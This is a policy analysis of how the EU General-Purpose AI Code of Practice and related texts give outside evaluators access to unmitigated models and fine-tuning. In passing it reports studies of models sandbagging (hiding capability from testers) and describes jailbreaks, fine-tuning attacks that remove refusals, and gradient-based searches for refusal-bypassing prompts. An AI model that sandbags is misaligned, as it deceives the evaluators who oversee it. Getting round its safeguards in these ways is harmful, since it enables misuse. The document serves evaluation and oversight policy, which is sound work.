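# Access to Unmitigated Models and Fine-Tuning for External Evaluators in AI Codes, Laws and Bills

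## What evaluators ask for and how a legal text can grant it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer network. Outside organisations also run some of these tests, including METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Developers train the version that customers will use to refuse the requests that make up these tests, and often put filters around it too. Outside evaluators therefore ask for a version of the model without these protections and for permission to train the model further, neither of which ordinary customers get.

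For a long time, developers alone decided whether outside evaluators got access to their models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the EU, the UK and the US had all recognised the value of outside safety research, but none had made access for outside researchers mandatory. Several kinds of text now address such access: the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, US state laws and bills, US federal proposals, and model legislation and access standards by academics and policy groups. How much each obliges a developer to do depends on a few words of drafting, which are hard to understand without some idea of how a model comes to refuse requests.

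### Refusals and filters

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and it learns to refuse requests mostly in later training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an example of this later training. The company first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case sample responses that reason about the company's refusal policy. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. This step includes both harmless and harmful queries, to sharpen the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. The effects of all this training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

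Filters are separate from the model. They are usually classifiers, programs that read the model's inputs or outputs and flag what looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse as layers of a single approach. A filter can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older, weaker model answers queries to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted organisations under the name Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions.

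Switching off a model's filters leaves its trained refusals in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", yet the model still refused about nine in ten malicious coding requests in a test without the production filters. A legal text that grants access to a model "without safeguards" therefore needs to specify whether that means without filters, without trained refusals, or both.

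Refusals make it hard for a tester to measure what a model can do, because a model that can write a working attack program but declines will produce much the same transcript as one that cannot. Some models are also trained to give a harmless partial answer to a borderline request, which a tester may easily mistake for ignorance. Filters can also stop a flagged prompt from reaching the model under test. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts how testers who used Anthropic's own apps had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered. In the SRE Bench results reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), older Claude models had taken over on 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks.

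One objection to testing without filters, also raised in the DeepLearning.AI article, is that the score then describes a version the public cannot reach. The objection is a good one for a customer choosing a product, but weaker when the question is how much harm a model could do, because users find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and thieves may steal the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that results reported only with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. It is sensible to measure the capability with the safeguards off and, separately, how well the safeguards hold.

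### Unmitigated versions and fine-tuning

An unmitigated model is a version whose safety mitigations are absent, removed or switched off. The usual kind is the helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. In a test that simulated political influence campaigns on social media, Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part.

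A helpful-only model is an imperfect stand-in for the released one. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot for much of its biology testing and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a forum post, reports that in one setting a helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged (hid what it could do) much more often than the ordinary version. An evaluator who receives such a model therefore also needs to know how the developer made it and how much it differs from the released model.

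Fine-tuning access gives an evaluator permission and the technical means to train the model further on data the evaluator chooses. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers. The evaluator uploads examples, the developer's system runs the training, and the evaluator queries the resulting model. The purpose is elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full capability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in models built to underperform, while prompting was unreliable and training against refusals did not work.

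Fine-tuning also imitates what an attacker might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using tasks related to creating biological threats and hacking exercises, and then compared the results with other models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious parties could modify the model in the same way after release. The case for such testing is clearest for models that outsiders can modify, either because the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. For a closed model without such a service, the case rests more on the possibility that the weights could be stolen and the chance that prompting alone has missed something.

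An example shows what each kind of access adds. Suppose an evaluator gives a model twenty exercises in breaking into a power company's simulated network. The released version refuses all twenty. A helpful-only version attempts them all and completes six. The evaluator then fine-tunes the helpful-only version on worked solutions to other exercises of the same kind, and it completes fourteen of the original twenty. Querying the released version shows that its refusals hold against plain requests, but doesn't measure its skill. Six is roughly the number a person could complete with the model after getting past the refusals, and fourteen is roughly the number if that person could also train it. Some of the rise from six to fourteen may be newly taught skill, since Taylor and colleagues saw training raise the scores of some models that had hidden nothing. That hardly matters for estimating what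 an attacker could achieve, but it matters a good deal for establishing whether the model was sandbagging.

### How deep the access goes

Researchers commonly classify access by how much of the model the evaluator can see or change. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and make some changes to the model. White-box access extends to all of the model's internal activity and to gradients, which the training process uses to determine how to adjust each weight.

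In their table, Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box access, along with the ability to turn off classifiers, because the evaluator still sees only outputs. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data counts as grey-box access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training, counts as white-box access. However, the short definition of white-box access earlier in the paper includes fine-tuning without distinguishing between the two kinds. Charnock and colleagues also group these forms of access into three levels, meant to define "appropriate" in the EU Code.

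Depth of access and model version are separate matters for a drafter. "Black-box access" can mean access to a helpful-only model or to the public product, so a clause that grants only "black-box access" lets the developer choose the public product. Fine-tuning access can partly make up for a missing helpful-only version, because an evaluator can often train refusals away, but only if the developer does not screen the training data. This is why the table lists "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

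Developers have a serious security objection to granting this access. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Datasets and methods that bring out harmful behaviour could leak and help others do the same. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to gradients and internal activity could, in extreme cases, let someone reconstruct the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do, using non-disclosure agreements, or having the work done on site. This seems right for theft of the weights, because querying a helpful-only model through a controlled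 interface need not make theft much easier. It is less convincing for misuse, because a dangerous answer can be misused as soon as the wrong person reads it. Developers are acting on these concerns. Anthropic, in describing an outside test of its models' resistance to hidden instructions, wrote that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers enabled.

### Evaluators and auditors

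A law may also give access to somebody who never tests the model. An external evaluator is a person or body independent of the developer that tests the model itself. A compliance auditor is an independent body that checks whether the developer followed a law or its own safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The auditor may work entirely from records and interviews. If a developer promises in its safety framework to run a biology test before every release, an auditor can establish from the files that staff ran the test on time, but someone needs access to the model to judge how closely the test measured its real ability.

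In ordinary usage, "audit" and "evaluation" overlap. Harrington and Vermeulen quote a definition of AI auditing that covers independent evaluation of a system's performance, fairness or safety, which would include most of what evaluators do. The word "audit" in a bill is therefore weak evidence of what kind of examination is meant, and readers have to rely on the list of what the auditor may inspect. Harrington and Vermeulen also separate "second party" research, which the developer authorises and facilitates, from "third party" research, which is fully independent of the developer. Testing before release nearly always needs the developer's cooperation, so a statute that calls for an "independent" evaluator needs to specify whether that means independence from the developer's money, its choice of tester, or its control over publication.

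### The parts of an access clause

The provision that says what a developer must give an evaluator or auditor is an access clause. It can have six parts, and an invented clause is the easiest way to see them:

*Before making a frontier model available to the public, a developer shall give a qualified independent evaluator such access as is reasonably necessary to a version of the model without safety mitigations, except where access would endanger national security. A developer that fails to do so is liable to a civil penalty of up to $1 million.*

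| Part | What it fixes | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or condition that starts the duty | Making a frontier model available to the public |
| Recipient | Who receives access | A qualified independent evaluator |
| Object of access | What the developer must provide | A version of the model without safety mitigations |
| Qualifier | Wording that makes the duty depend on judgement or circumstance | "such access as is reasonably necessary" |
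| Exit | When the developer owes nothing | Danger to national security |
| Sanction | What follows a breach | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |

This clause is less strict than it first appears. The developer picks the evaluator, because no one else has the power to, and the clause does not apply to a model that the company uses only internally. It also does not give the evaluator fine-tuning access. A developer could argue that switching off the filters is enough to produce a version "without safety mitigations", although the natural meaning of "safety mitigations" also includes trained refusals.

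The qualifier "reasonably necessary" is harder to judge. It limits the developer's discretion, because a regulator or court can compare the access the test required with the access the evaluator got. A company that offered only the public product for a test that the product's refusals prevent would have a poor case. If the clause instead read "such access as the developer considers necessary", the company would mainly have to show that it had considered the matter honestly. Under either wording, the duty depends on someone being able to review the decision and learning that the evaluator asked for more access than it got. An exit, by contrast, removes the duty entirely once its condition holds, however much access the test would have needed.

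### What force the text has

The same sentence can bind a company or have no legal effect, depending on the document it appears in. In a statute that is in force, it binds every developer the law covers, whether or not the developer agrees, and the authorities named in the law can impose its sanctions.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the Code is tied to a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce their risks. A Signatory, a company that has signed the Code, can rely on it to show that it meets those duties. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other adequate means. An access clause in the Code is therefore weaker than a statutory requirement but much stronger than a promise with no law behind it,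 such as the commitment to internal and external security testing that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies gave the White House in 2023. Anthropic, for example, covers the Code in the same compliance framework as a statute, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

A pending bill is not binding. Legislators can rewrite its access clause or let the bill die at the end of a session, so a quotation from a bill means little without the version and date. Model legislation is even further from being law. Academics or policy groups write it as a template, and it takes effect only if a legislature enacts it. They don't have to win a vote, so they can specify access that a bill's sponsor might have to bargain away. An access standard written by a private group isn't binding at first either, but it can become binding without a vote if a developer and an evaluator write it into their contract.

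## What the EU Code says about unmitigated versions and fine-tuning

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The rules on evaluator access are in the safety and security chapter, which matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. The chapter, part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every Signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

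Appendix 3 of the chapter governs how Signatories test for these risks. It applies to the full risk assessment, which a Signatory must complete at least before it places a model on the EU market. Signatories also run lighter tests, often automated, throughout development. These "need not adhere to Appendix 3", so an evaluator can't use the appendix to demand access to a partly trained model unless the lighter tests have led the Signatory to start a full assessment early.

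### The version with the fewest safety mitigations

The main access clause is Appendix 3.4, point (1). It requires Signatories to give the teams that run the tests "adequate access to the model" for the evaluations that Appendix 3 describes. These teams are in the first place the company's own, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to outside evaluators. The clause then lists what the access includes, "as appropriate":

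- activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input;
- gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model derives the probability of each possible next word;
- chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers;
- other technical details;
- the version or versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", for example a helpful-only version, "if it exists".

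The last item avoids the ambiguity of phrases like "without safeguards". The examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 of the chapter include both filtering a model's inputs and outputs and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. If a company has a helpful-only version but gives the evaluator the public model with the filters switched off, that model still has its trained refusals, so it isn't the version with the fewest mitigations.

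"Fewest" is also a weaker standard than "none", for a practical reason. Another example of a mitigation in Measure 5.1 is cleaning the training data, which can mean leaving out dangerous material so that the model never learns it. A company can't undo that afterwards without training a new model. The clause calls only for the least mitigated version the company has.

Taken literally, the wording could mean the base model, which has been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. It is awkward to test because it tends to continue a text rather than carry out a task. The helpful-only example suggests that the drafters had a more usable version in mind. The wording also doesn't establish how to rank two versions that each lack a different mitigation, such as one without filters and one without refusals. Since the clause covers "version(s)",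 an evaluator could reasonably ask for both.

The glossary supports the clause with an unusual definition of "model". A model can have many versions, including versions with different safety mitigations. In risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, corresponding versions with "limited or no" mitigations, and widely used versions. When the chapter requires a Signatory to evaluate "the model", the Signatory must therefore generally test the unmitigated versions as well as its public product, even if no outside evaluator asks it to.

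This definition applies only "as the context requires", and where the chapter compares one model with another, "model" means a single version. More importantly, it covers only existing versions and doesn't oblige a company to make new ones. A company that has never trained a helpful-only version can say so, and the evaluator then gets the closest available version.

Other provisions complicate that answer. Appendix 3.4 also requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Appendix 3.1 requires valid and reproducible tests, and the glossary's examples of good practice include rerunning a test with mitigations of different strengths, which takes more than one version of the model. A company without a helpful-only version still has to get past the refusals, and one common way is to train the model not to refuse.

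After a model's release, Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations "with regard to the systemic risk". It again gives the helpful-only version as the example. The added words mean that the version required depends on the risk being tested, so a biology evaluator needs the version with the weakest protections against biological misuse. Evaluators also get both versions' chains of thought where available. Measure 3.5 doesn't mention activations, gradients or logits.

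### Where fine-tuning appears

Neither access clause mentions fine-tuning. Two other parts of Appendix 3 mention it, as something evaluators do and as something attackers do.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques in their evaluations, to reduce the risk that a test brings out too little of what the model can do and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. Examples include adjusting the computing power the model uses while answering, rate limits, tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps), "and conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering". At a minimum, the elicitation must match both what people likely to misuse the model could achieve and how the company expects others to use the model.

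Appendix 3.3 requires Signatories to test how well their safety mitigations withstand attacks, and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning as its two examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. The only direct way to test whether a model's refusals survive such an attack is to fine-tune the model.

Appendix 3.4 lists gradients and activations, which are among the deepest forms of access, but oddly omits fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, a shallower form that many evaluators want more. Charnock and colleagues class gradients and activations as white-box access, but such fine-tuning only as grey-box access.

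### Whether fine-tuning access follows anyway

An evaluator could argue that the chapter grants fine-tuning access without naming it. Under Appendix 3.4, whether access is "adequate" depends on the evaluations that Appendix 3 requires, and some of those involve training the model. A team that can't train the model can't run a fine-tuning attack, so its access is inadequate for that test. The list of what access includes is also open-ended, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a "non-exhaustive set" that is the minimum required and indicates further items. A recital, one of the opening statements that guide how to read the chapter, adds that Signatories should interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

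This argument rests mainly on the duty to match likely misusers, and its strength depends on the model. Where outsiders can fine-tune the model, an evaluation that relies on prompting alone falls below the minimum in Appendix 3.2. The argument is harder to make where only someone who had stolen the weights could fine-tune it. Whether a thief counts as a likely misuser depends on the risk scenarios in the assessment, which Measure 2.2 leaves the Signatory to write. A Signatory could set itself a low bar by including only attackers who type prompts into the public product. It would have some trouble defending the omission of theft, though, because elsewhere the chapter requires most Signatories to protect their weights against outside criminals and insiders.

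For closed models, sandbagging is the better reason to include fine-tuning in evaluations, because the duty to minimise deception doesn't depend on who might misuse the model. If Taylor and colleagues' result from training on a correct demonstration holds for frontier models, it will be hard to argue that an evaluation without any fine-tuning is state of the art in detecting sandbagging.

The company can reply with good reason that Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 require it to "ensure" that evaluations meet a standard but don't say who must do the training. It can fine-tune the model itself and give the evaluator the result, which is another version of the model. The glossary expressly mentions "versions fine-tuned for different purposes". Appendix 3.2 also mentions fine-tuning only after the words "such as", so a company could try to show that other techniques bring out the model's capabilities just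 as well. One of the recitals supports this argument, since it favours recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety at lower cost.

The evaluator might answer that the list includes gradients, and that gradients are what training runs on. This is true but doesn't get the evaluator very far. In its simplest form, one step of training works like this:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

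The gradient indicates which direction to move each weight. Fine-tuning means moving the weights, computing a new gradient for the changed model, and repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. An evaluator who can only read gradients can't make even the first change. Some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added numbers instead, but the evaluator still needs a way to insert those numbers into the running model. Reading gradients is useful for other things, such as searching for prompts that get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Appendix 3.4 doesn't mention access to the weights themselves, which would have allowed evaluators to fine-tune the model on their own machines.

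A company could consistently give an evaluator access to gradients but hesitate to allow fine-tuning, because the two carry different risks. The main worry with gradients is that someone could copy the model or its design, while fine-tuning can produce a model more dangerous than the original. This difference weakens the argument that a company that trusts an evaluator with gradients has little security reason to refuse fine-tuning, a shallower form of access.

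The Code's wording supports the evaluator's view that someone has to fine-tune the model in many cases, and the company's view that it may do the work itself. In practice, the difference is who chooses the training data, because the training usually runs on the company's system either way. That choice matters a lot. Suppose a helpful-only model completes six of an evaluator's twenty hacking exercises, and a version the company fine-tuned completes nine. Nine may be close to the model's limit, or the company may have used weak examples or stopped training early. The evaluator can't tell which without trying other data.

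An evaluator's most defensible claim to fine-tuning access, though also the narrowest, arises when its method depends on training the model on its own examples, as some tests for sandbagging do. A version trained on the company's examples isn't adequate for that evaluation. The evaluator could then ask the company either to train the model on the evaluator's data or to provide a training interface. This claim is harder to make under Measure 3.5, which isn't tied to the evaluations in Appendix 3. After release, an outside evaluator can count on fine-tuning only if the company has published the weights, which is one of the ways Measure 3.5 allows the company to provide access.

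The company also has to describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and what access the internal and external teams had, in its Model Report, the safety report it sends to the Commission's AI Office. The report should therefore show whether anyone fine-tuned the model and, if so, who.

### How the wording changed between the drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code over about nine months, and the Commission released three drafts for comment. It announced the first on 14 November 2024 in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). That draft set a general direction and left much of the detail for later. Commenters asked for clarification, for example of what "state-of-the-art model evaluations" meant, and the drafters said they made most of their changes to the testing rules in the second draft in response to such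 requests.

The next version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), treated both unmitigated versions and fine-tuning as optional tools. Under its measure on elicitation, state-of-the-art work "could include, for example" fine-tuning, the ability to disable safeguards, and the use of base or helpful-only models. Its test for "state of the art" was stricter than anything in the final chapter, because the combination of techniques had to match the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones, including techniques the company used only internally. The draft was vague about access. Evaluators were to have enough "model access" to do their work properly, and Signatories would commit to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access for more of them, after weighing the benefits and drawbacks for security.

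The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) had the strongest fine-tuning provision of any version of the Code. Measure II.4.11 said that access "shall cover, as necessary, fine-tuning access to elicit model capabilities". The same sentence listed logits, sufficiently high rate limits, inputs and outputs including chains of thought, "access to the model without safeguards", and tools such as a browser. The draft also called for grey-box and white-box access where a case-by-case assessment showed a need, and defined white-box access to include inspection of the full weights.

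In notes printed with the third draft, the drafters said they had expanded this measure because it now served as guidance for both internal and external testing. Many commenters had complained that the previous version gave too little detail about what counted as sufficient access. But the drafters also wrote that companies should give increased access only where "strictly necessary", and under the measure itself, Signatories were to provide the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous testing.

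| Point | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated version | Optional tool for elicitation | "access to the model without safeguards", as necessary | Version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", as appropriate |
| Fine-tuning access | Absent from the measure on access | Named, as necessary | Absent from both access clauses |
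| Fine-tuning in the rules on elicitation | Example in the measure | Example in a proposed recital | Example in Appendix 3.2 |
| Access to the model's internals | Signatories work towards grey-box and white-box access | Grey-box and white-box access case by case, including inspection of weights | Activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate, with no mention of weights |
| Limit on access | Costs and benefits for security | Lowest level sufficient for rigorous testing | Signatories consider security risks and take protective measures |
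| Matching likely misusers | Match their realistic abilities | Match their realistic abilities where misuse is relevant | Match their abilities at least |

The final text is weaker than the third draft in some places and stronger in others. It drops fine-tuning access and the inspection of weights. It replaces the model "without safeguards" with the version with the fewest mitigations, such as the helpful-only version if there is one. It also drops the example of base models, which both earlier drafts had mentioned. It is stronger in that it expressly mentions gradients for evaluators and no longer says that companies should give the lowest sufficient level of access. It also defines "model" broadly, while the third draft's glossary had no entry for the word. Finally, it makes the duty to match likely misusers a minimum, whereas the third draft had stressed that some of them might not be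 able to elicit a model fully.

The drafters' notes partly explain why the Code moved away from "without safeguards". In the third draft, the drafters had already softened a separate duty to report a model's risks before and after mitigation. They did so because commenters had pointed out that removing some protections, such as alignment techniques built into a model's initial training, may not be appropriate. The same reasoning would favour "fewest" over "without", although the drafters did not make that connection.

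They gave no comparable explanation for dropping fine-tuning access. The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups published a statement with the final chapter that refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but doesn't discuss model access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, reproduces the statement in its web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

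Industry comments suggest a possible motive, but only indirectly. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to replace the emphasis on grey-box and white-box access in Measure II.4.11 with more flexible forms of cooperation. Its examples included bug bounties and outside contributions to tests that the company runs itself, which is close to the arrangement in which the company does the fine-tuning. The paper argued that the science of AI evaluation is young, that few outside experts can assess these risks, and that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It didn't mention fine-tuning or unmitigated versions. If the drafters were responding to such objections, they conceded less than the paper requested, since they removed the terms "grey-box"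 and "white-box" but kept most of what those terms covered in the list.

A company could use this history against an evaluator who claims fine-tuning access, because removing words from a draft normally suggests that the drafters didn't want the duty. That inference is weaker here because the drafters also took rate limits and tools off the access list between March and July, and both now appear in Appendix 3.2 next to fine-tuning. It would be absurd to conclude that a company may now limit an evaluator's queries until the test becomes impossible. The drafters may just have sorted the material, putting techniques for bringing out a model's abilities in one place and the parts of the model that a company has to open up in another. Fine-tuning also gained some standing within the rules on elicitation. The third draft's measure on elicitation mentioned it only in material for a possible recital,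 while Appendix 3.2 names it in the provision itself.

However, the sorting explanation is incomplete because fine-tuning differs from rate limits. An evaluator necessarily benefits when a company raises its rate limits, but a company can fine-tune the model itself without giving the evaluator access to the training. Moving fine-tuning out of the access list therefore made a practical difference that moving rate limits did not. The deletion is moderate evidence against a general right to fine-tuning access, but it has little bearing on whether someone must fine-tune the model.

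### Amendments since July 2025

The chapter appears to be unchanged. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code still listed 10 July 2025 as the publication date and mentioned no amendment. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in 2027.

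The AI Office could clarify the Code's position on fine-tuning without an amendment, because Signatories agreed to read the chapter together with any guidance from the Office. The Office also chairs a taskforce of Signatories meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. Guidance stating that adequate access includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, at least in tests for sandbagging, would resolve most of the disagreement.

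## What "appropriate" and "adequate" require in the EU Code

Until the AI Office issues such guidance, companies and evaluators have to interpret the access clause from its wording. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators get "adequate access", "including, as appropriate," access to several listed items. The last item is the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as" a helpful-only version, "if it exists". Signatories must also take security risks into account. Each of these phrases gives a company a possible reason to provide less access. The strength of that reason depends largely on the chapter's glossary, which defines some of the words more strictly than ordinary usage does.

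### The defined terms

Glossary terms carry their defined meaning wherever they appear in the chapter. Four of the definitions in Samwald and colleagues matter here:

- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through" best practice, the state of the art or newer methods that go further still.
- "Best practice" means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the ones that best assess and mitigate those risks at a given time.
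- "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- "Including", as mentioned above, introduces a minimum to which further items may be added.

The Code does not define "adequate", but Appendix 3.4 provides a way to measure it. Access is adequate if a competent team could use it to run the evaluations that Appendix 3 requires, to the standard that the appendix sets. Because someone other than the company can check this, "adequate" is the firmest word in the clause.

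### Whether the list is optional

In everyday drafting, "as appropriate" often means little more than "if you see fit". A company that reads it this way would treat every item on the list as optional. This reading has some merit. The list includes gradients, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The drafters can hardly have meant every evaluator of every model to get everything on the list, so "as appropriate" must allow some items to be left out.

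The clause is stricter when read with the glossary's definitions. It then grants adequate access, which includes at least the listed items that are suitable and necessary for assessing the risk. The company can leave out an item only if it isn't needed for the evaluation. The company still makes that decision first, but its decision can be wrong. If every item were optional, the "minimum" could be empty and the definition of "including" would have no effect.

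The rest of Appendix 3.4 supports the stricter reading. Evaluation teams must also get appropriate information and time, and the text says that what is appropriate depends on the systemic risk and the evaluation method. The item on access gives no such criteria, but it would be strange if the time a team gets depended on the needs of the evaluation while its access depended on the company's preferences. A company could still argue that the drafters left the criteria out on purpose.

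Evaluators have a harder time with the word "necessary", because a lot of access is useful without being necessary. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

With logits, the evaluator could calculate the probability of that answer directly. The company might reply that logits save effort but aren't necessary, since the evaluator can run 3,000 queries instead. That is reasonable if the evaluator has enough time and a high enough rate limit, but not if the test has thousands of questions and each attempt takes an hour.

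A company that refuses an item therefore needs a reason connected to the evaluation. Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of their key decisions in assessing risk and to be able to justify relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one. The AI Office can request these justifications, but the measure gives evaluators no right to see them. A company would have trouble justifying a decision to withhold logits merely because it preferred not to share them.

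### The helpful-only version

"As appropriate" may not apply to the helpful-only version, the one with the fewest mitigations. The phrase comes right after "including", so the natural reading is that it covers everything that follows. However, "access to" appears twice after it, first before the activations, gradients and other technical items, and again before the helpful-only version. The technical items end with "and/or other technical details", which seems to close that list. An evaluator could argue that "as appropriate" qualifies only the technical items and that the company must provide the helpful-only version in every case. EU courts often compare the language versions of a law when its grammar is unclear, but they can't do that here because the Code is officially published only in English, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its web edition.

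Measure 3.5, on access after release, is better evidence. It includes the same version without "as appropriate", and applies that phrase only to the means of access, such as an interface or a visit to the company's premises. It would be odd for evaluators to have a firm claim to the version after release, when the harm may already have happened, and a weaker one before. On the other hand, the drafters left the phrase out here, so their use of it for access before release may have been deliberate.

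The position of "as appropriate" slightly favours the company, but it makes little practical difference. Even if the phrase covers the helpful-only version, the company must provide that version wherever the evaluation needs it, which is nearly always the case when the public model refuses the test's prompts. The Model Report must also compare the risks with mitigations in place and with the model "fully elicited", which is hard to do without a version that answers. The position of the phrase would matter mainly for tests that the public model doesn't refuse, such as tests of general programming skill.

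The words "such as" make the helpful-only version an example of what the company must provide. "If it exists" is in the same brackets and qualifies only that example, so a company without a helpful-only version must still provide the closest version it has. That may be a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) from before the model learned to refuse.

Companies still have a reason not to train a helpful-only version for their own research, because they would have to share it, and the clause doesn't forbid deleting old checkpoints. Other parts of the chapter discourage such avoidance. Under Measure 4.1, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin that takes account of possible "under-elicitation". If its evaluators had to work around refusals, their result is less certain and the margin should be wider, which could mean stronger safeguards or a delayed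 release. Training a helpful-only version may be easier, provided that the AI Office insists on the margin.

### The instruction on security

When Signatories judge whether "heightened model access" is adequate, they must "take into account the potential risks to model security" and implement appropriate security measures. Security is the only consideration, other than the needs of the evaluation, that the clause lets a company weigh. The Code does not define "heightened", but it presumably means more access than customers get, which would include helpful-only versions as well as gradients.

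The instruction doesn't give security priority over testing, and it also requires protective measures, so the expected response to a risk is usually to protect the access, for example with a controlled interface. Giving less access makes sense only where protection would not be enough. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing a model by its outputs alone to doing biology without a microscope, and argues that outside assessors need expanded access to deal with systemic risks effectively.

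"Model security" is also narrower than it sounds. Commitment 6 of the chapter, on security, concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. An authorised evaluator misusing a helpful-only model's answers is a serious danger, but it isn't strictly a risk to the model's security. A company that refuses access because of this danger would do better to rely on the chapter's general purpose of reducing systemic risk, since an evaluation shouldn't itself create much of that risk.

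Outside evaluators' access under Appendix 3.5 is also "without prejudice to" a provision on background checks for employees and contractors who might get read or write access to unreleased weights. An evaluator who only queries a model gets neither kind of access. But fine-tuning a model through the company's interface changes a copy of the weights, and a cautious company could call that write access even though the evaluator never sees them. The evaluator would then have to pass a background check, which would justify delaying access but not refusing it.

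### Whose practice sets the standard

The definition of "best practice" is circular in a way that helps companies, because it depends on what providers themselves accept. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk obligations. If none of them lets outside evaluators fine-tune a model, each can point to the others and argue that fine-tuning access isn't best practice. The earlier *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* instead defined state-of-the-art evaluation methods as those that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators.

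The definition isn't completely circular, because it concerns the methods that companies accept as best at assessing risk, which may differ from those they let outsiders use. Anthropic has used helpful-only versions in its own testing, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. These choices are evidence of what the companies think works, so their internal practices can raise the standard as well as lower it.

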